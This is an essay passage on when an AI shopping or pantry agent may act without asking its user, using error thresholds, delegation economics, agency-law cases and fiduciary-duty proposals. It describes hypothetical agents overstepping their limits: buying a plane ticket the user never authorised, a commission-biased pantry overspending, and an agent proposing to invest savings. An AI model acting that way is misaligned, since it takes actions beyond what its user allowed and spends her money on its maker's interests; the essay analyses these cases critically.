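An agent that has placed 52 weekly grocery orders without a mistake easily meets the first standard. But its true error rate could still be as high as 5.6%. If it bought $500 fares with that error rate, it would lose her an average of $28 per fare, 140 times the cost of asking.

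Even 7,500 perfect milk orders would not be enough, because they show that the agent knows which milk she drinks and when it runs out, and neither fact has much to do with whether she can travel on December 20. The record may also overstate the agent's accuracy, because it usually contains only the mistakes that somebody reported. The smart pantry's owner finished the large bags, so the pantry could have counted every one as a success.

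The rule gives an agent very little authority when it infers preferences in less familiar situations. The agent in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment matched 74% of people's later choices, so it should act unasked only if a mistake would cost less than about 77 cents.

Even in a familiar category, the loss can be larger than the designers expect. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) cites a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees.

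The time it takes to answer a question also varies. The traveler can tap "yes" in a second, but she might need ten minutes to check her calendar and call her mother. If those ten minutes are worth $5 to her, the threshold for the fare falls to 99%. An agent that asked only questions she could answer in a second would save her time, but she would often answer without thinking.

If she values making the decision at *v*, being asked costs her only *c* − *v*, and the threshold becomes

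*p > 1 − (c − v)/L*

Once *v* exceeds *c*, the threshold is above 100% and the agent should always ask, however sure it is.

A more basic problem is that the rule doesn't account for permission. Even if the traveler had told the agent never to buy a fare without her, an agent that followed only the rule would buy one as soon as it was 99.96% sure. The rule is useful for deciding when to ask about actions she has already let the agent take, but it can't determine which actions those are.

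### Discretion in delegation theory

Economists have studied how much freedom a boss should give a subordinate who knows more than she does but wants something slightly different. In Bengt Holmström's *On The Theory of Delegation*, the boss chooses a set of permitted decisions and the subordinate picks the one he prefers.

Suppose the right weekly grocery budget is equally likely to be anything from $50 to $150, depending on what has run out. A pantry knows the right figure each week, and its owner doesn't. But this pantry's maker earns a commission on sales, so the pantry would spend *b* dollars too much if it could. If the owner's loss grows with the square of the error, her best policy is to let the pantry spend what it likes up to a cap:

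*cap = $150 − b*

With a bias of $10, the cap is $140. The pantry then spends $10 too little in the most expensive week and $10 too much in ordinary weeks. The cap falls to $120 with a bias of $30 and to $100 with a bias of $50. Under the $100 cap, the pantry spends exactly $100 every week. The owner could have set that budget herself, so she gains nothing from the pantry's information.

How much freedom the agent should have depends on both its bias and how much more it knows than the principal. If the right figure varied only between $95 and $105, a bias of $5 would be enough to justify a fixed budget of $100. In the first example, the same bias would leave the cap at $145. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, show that letting the agent choose freely within a range is also best in more general settings if its preferences are close enough to the principal's.

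*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who hasn't studied a proposal often does best to approve it, because she would probably pick something worse. Her subordinate then has real authority, even though she could overrule him. Users who approve an agent's requests without reading them are in a similar position to the boss.

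Aghion and Tirole's equations can be used to work out what the right to overrule is worth. Let *B* be the value to a user of her best option, and *α* the share of that value that she gets on average from the option the agent favors. She finds her best option with probability *E*, and the agent finds its favorite with probability *e*. If those probabilities don't depend on who decides, the right to overrule is worth

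*E × e × (1 − α) × B*

Suppose the best health plan is worth $1,000 to her, *α* is 0.8 and *e* is 0.9. If she studies the plans and has a 50% chance of finding the best one, her veto is worth $90. If she taps through the screens and has a 2% chance, the veto is worth $3.60. A veto she uses without looking barely protects her, but she still has a reason to keep it, since she can start reading when a decision matters to her.

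Aghion and Tirole expect principals to delegate decisions that matter little to them or on which they can trust the agent, and to keep the ones they already understand well. They also argue that delegation encourages initiative, because a subordinate puts more work into a proposal that nobody can overrule. That reason hardly applies to software, which can research a purchase just as thoroughly when the user makes the final decision.

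In this theory, an agent's discretion depends on how closely its aims match the principal's and how much more it knows than she does. A year of good orders matters only as evidence about those two things. But the theory also assumes that the principal knows what she wants and roughly how far the agent's aims differ from hers, so a pantry owner who has never heard of the commission can't set the right cap.

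### What courts infer from acquiescence

The law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others, is more generous to agents in one respect, because courts sometimes infer authority from what a principal has let happen before. Under the general test in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), part of an influential summary of American law, an agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes that the principal wishes it to act, and that belief accords with what she has expressed to it. The traveler's agent could be quite sure that she wanted the ticket, but she had expressed only that it should watch the fares.

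Conduct can also express a wish. In *Mill Street Church of Christ v. Hogan* (Court of Appeals of Kentucky, 1990), a church had hired Bill Hogan to paint its building. On earlier jobs, it had let him hire his brother Sam to help. This time the church's elders wanted a different man if Bill needed help, but they never told Bill he had to hire that man. Bill hired Sam, who fell from a ladder and broke his arm. The court held that Bill had authority to hire Sam, and it called prior similar practices one of the most important factors. The elders' preference didn't help the church because they hadn't told Bill about it.

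If courts treated software the same way, a user who let her agent reorder coffee for a year might have authorized the next order, even if she had privately decided to switch to tea. But judges have limited this inference. In the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *Brientnall v. Peters* (1934), a man had arranged mortgages for a lender and collected the interest for about 12 years. The lender had also accepted repayments of principal through him "in some cases". The court found that this did not show he had general authority to collect principal. Past approvals support only further acts of the same kind, and they must be frequent enough and close enough together to justify the inference.

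The Arkansas Supreme Court's *Central Surety & Insurance Corporation v. O. & S. Wholesale Company, Inc* (1937) adds that a principal can't acquiesce in conduct it doesn't know about. A local insurance agent had authority to issue certain official and court bonds. He told a wholesaler that it was also insured against theft by a new employee. Within about a week, the employee disappeared with the money he had collected and the wholesaler's car. The insurer didn't have to pay, because the agent's authority over one class of bond didn't extend to another and there was almost no evidence that anyone above him had known he was making such promises.

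By these standards, a year of grocery orders gives an agent some grounds to place the next grocery order, but hardly any to buy a plane ticket. A user who approved requests without understanding them may not have acquiesced in anything.

The cases are an imperfect guide for designers, because a court decides after the event who should bear a loss. The Kentucky judges thought it would be very unfair to Sam Hogan if the church could deny his brother's authority, but no similar consideration applies when an agent is deciding whether to buy something. Human agents also have more to lose than software, which can't owe money. In Riedl and Desai's example, someone who spends $150 on shipping when the principal allowed up to $100 may have to pay the extra $50 personally. According to *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), the legal scholar Noam Kolt has also pointed out how hard it can be to establish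 what a principal has expressed to an AI agent and how much discretion that leaves.

### Duties of loyalty and care

Some scholars would rather put legal or ethical duties on whoever runs the agent. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) notes that conversational AI currently has no fiduciary duty to its users, which is the duty a trustee or lawyer has to act in another person's interests. Erickson argues that it should have one, and that the obligation should fall on the companies that build it.

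Lange argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) that developers of assistants that people use over long periods owe those users loyalty, care, good faith and candor. Under the duty of loyalty, a company must not let its interest in keeping users engaged shape the assistant at their expense. A company can breach this duty without harming anyone, just as a trustee does wrong by investing trust money in a venture she profits from, even if the venture succeeds. Riedl and Desai describe an agent that buys an item for $450 instead of $425 because its company has a deal with the seller. The user had set a limit of $500 and may never learn of the cheaper offer.

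Lange's duty of care suits the smart pantry case better than a test of loyalty, which the pantry would pass because its makers gained nothing from the extra chips. The duty of care includes looking for harm, so a developer breaches it by failing to check for a slowly building harm it could detect. The pantry's makers could have asked owners after a few months whether they were eating the way they wanted to.

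The duty of care may also cover asking before acting. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) list "adequate requests of user input" among the duties that other scholars have proposed for AI assistants. They also explain that open-ended duties might be needed because nobody can write a contract covering everything an agent might do, and few users read the contracts they accept.

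The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen have objected to broad proposals of this kind for digital platforms. According to Lange, their objections include that conflicts of interest are built into the platforms' business, that the duties would be hard to enforce at scale, and that the label might crowd out stronger regulation. In response, Lange limits the proposal to long-term assistants and offers it as a supplement to regulation. The proposal requires a company to stop an activity if it can neither remove a conflict of interest nor keep the conflict from affecting its decisions.

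Erickson considers the worry that a fiduciary agent would override people for their own good, for example by refusing to discuss vaping, and answers that it should warn and advise but usually leave the decision to the user. That seems right, and it also shows that fiduciary duties govern how an agent uses its authority without giving it more, so even perfect loyalty to the traveler wouldn't give an agent permission to buy her ticket.

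### Six conditions for extending authority

An agent's record can still be a good reason for it to offer to do more. Research on when people's choices are evidence of their welfare suggests what that record should show.

1. *The behavior was active.* The user chose, and didn't just leave a default in place or repeat a habit.
2. *It was informed.* She knew what the options were and what would follow from them.
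3. *It was stable across frames.* She chose the same way when the display, the default or the time of day changed.
4. *The agent didn't produce it.* The pattern began before the agent arrived, or it continues when the agent stops preselecting and filtering the options.
5. *She endorses it.* She doesn't just put up with it or wish she could stop.
6. *It comes from the same kind of decision.* The new decisions resemble the old ones in what matters to her, how much she could lose, and whether she could undo a mistake.

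When a pattern meets all six conditions, the agent has good grounds to ask her for authority over decisions of that kind, and her answer settles whether it has that authority. She can also give authority with no record, as people do when they hire an accountant they have just met, because the conditions limit only what an agent may conclude from her behavior.

An AI agent that manages a pantry might start by ordering groceries. After a year, it proposes signing its owner up for a discounted 12-month coffee subscription. Later, when its cheaper orders have cut her food bill by $40 a month, it proposes investing the savings in a fund.

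| Condition | Weekly milk | Yearly coffee subscription | Investing $40 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Yes, she used to pick it herself | She chose single bags, never a year's supply | No, the money simply stayed in her account |
| Informed | Yes | About the coffee, perhaps not the contract | No evidence |
| Stable across frames | Yes, in every shop and at any hour | Only if she bought it when the app ticked another brand | Untested |
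| Not produced by the agent | Yes, it began before the pantry | Doubtful if the pantry preselected the coffee | No, the pantry's orders created the surplus |
| Endorsed | Yes, she asked it to keep staples in stock | She likes the coffee but hasn't accepted a commitment | She has said nothing |
| Same kind of decision | Yes | No, it commits her future purchases | No |

Wider authority is easily justified for milk, and her request to keep staples in stock already gives the pantry permission. Chips are groceries too, but a switch to large bags would not be justified, because she chooses differently at noon and in the evening and doesn't endorse her evening choices. So even "groceries" is too broad a category for a single grant of authority.

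The subscription is a harder case because the pantry may be right that she loves the coffee. But her 50 separate orders show that she wanted coffee on 50 occasions, and she could have stopped at any time. If a delivery costs $15 a week and she goes off coffee after a month, a one-year contract she can't cancel would waste about $720. The pantry could reasonably suggest a subscription she can cancel at any time, and sign her up only if she agrees.

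The investment fails every test. Even if buying small bags of chips suggests that she is prudent and would like to save, it is no evidence of when her rent is due, whether she has debts, or how she would feel if the fund lost a fifth of its value. If the fund pays the pantry's maker a fee, the maker also has a conflict of interest that it didn't have with the milk. She could still authorize something narrower in one sentence, such as moving up to $40 a month into an ordinary savings account whenever more than $1,000 remains in checking.

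### Limits, expiry dates and easy reversal

Anyone who has used a cautious agent will object that this is too demanding. Suppose an agent makes 30 small decisions a week and gets 2% of them wrong, at $2 per mistake. The mistakes cost the user $1.20 a week. Answering a question about every decision, at 20 cents each, would cost her $6. She would be right to prefer the mistakes, and if the agent asked that often, she would also learn to stop reading its questions.

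The objection is sound for decisions like these. An agent shouldn't check six conditions every time it buys a carton of milk. It should check them once for each kind of decision, and accept weaker evidence where mistakes do little harm. Designers can also reduce the harm that mistakes cause.

A spending limit lowers how sure an agent must be before it buys something without asking. If the agent can't spend more than $10 on an unfamiliar item, it needs to be 98% sure the user wants it, instead of 99.96%. But 50 purchases of $10 add up to the price of a $500 plane ticket, so the limit should also cover the weekly total.

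An expiry date on the agent's permission to buy without asking helps when a habit continues after the reason for it has gone. The permission might lapse after six months, or sooner if the price jumps or the user moves. The agent should then go back to asking, so that the milk doesn't just stop arriving. If the agent only asked to renew the permission, the user might again say yes without thinking, so it should first show her what it bought under the old permission and which purchases she returned.

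Being able to reverse an action is the most useful protection because it lets the agent act first. Aghion and Tirole call a similar arrangement contingent delegation. The subordinate goes ahead without approval, and the boss can stop the project later at some cost, so she stops it only when it is bad enough to justify that cost. If returning an item costs a user $5 in time and trouble, she will keep a wrong item when fixing the mistake is worth less than $5 to her. The agent therefore shouldn't assume she wanted an item just because she kept it.

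She also has to notice the mistake. Suppose the airline gives a full refund within a day, canceling costs her $1 in effort, and she spots a wrong booking 95% of the time. The average loss from a wrong booking is then

*0.95 × $1 + 0.05 × $500 = $25.95*

The agent would still need to be about 99.2% sure before buying, and nearly all the remaining risk comes from bookings she doesn't notice. A clear message right after the purchase could reduce that risk more than a longer refund period would. The message would also interrupt her, but it would be easier to deal with than a question that holds up the purchase.

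With these protections, a user can safely let an agent handle most errands based on fairly little evidence of her preferences. The objection is much weaker for decisions like the savings plan, which come up so rarely that asking her about them adds almost no work.
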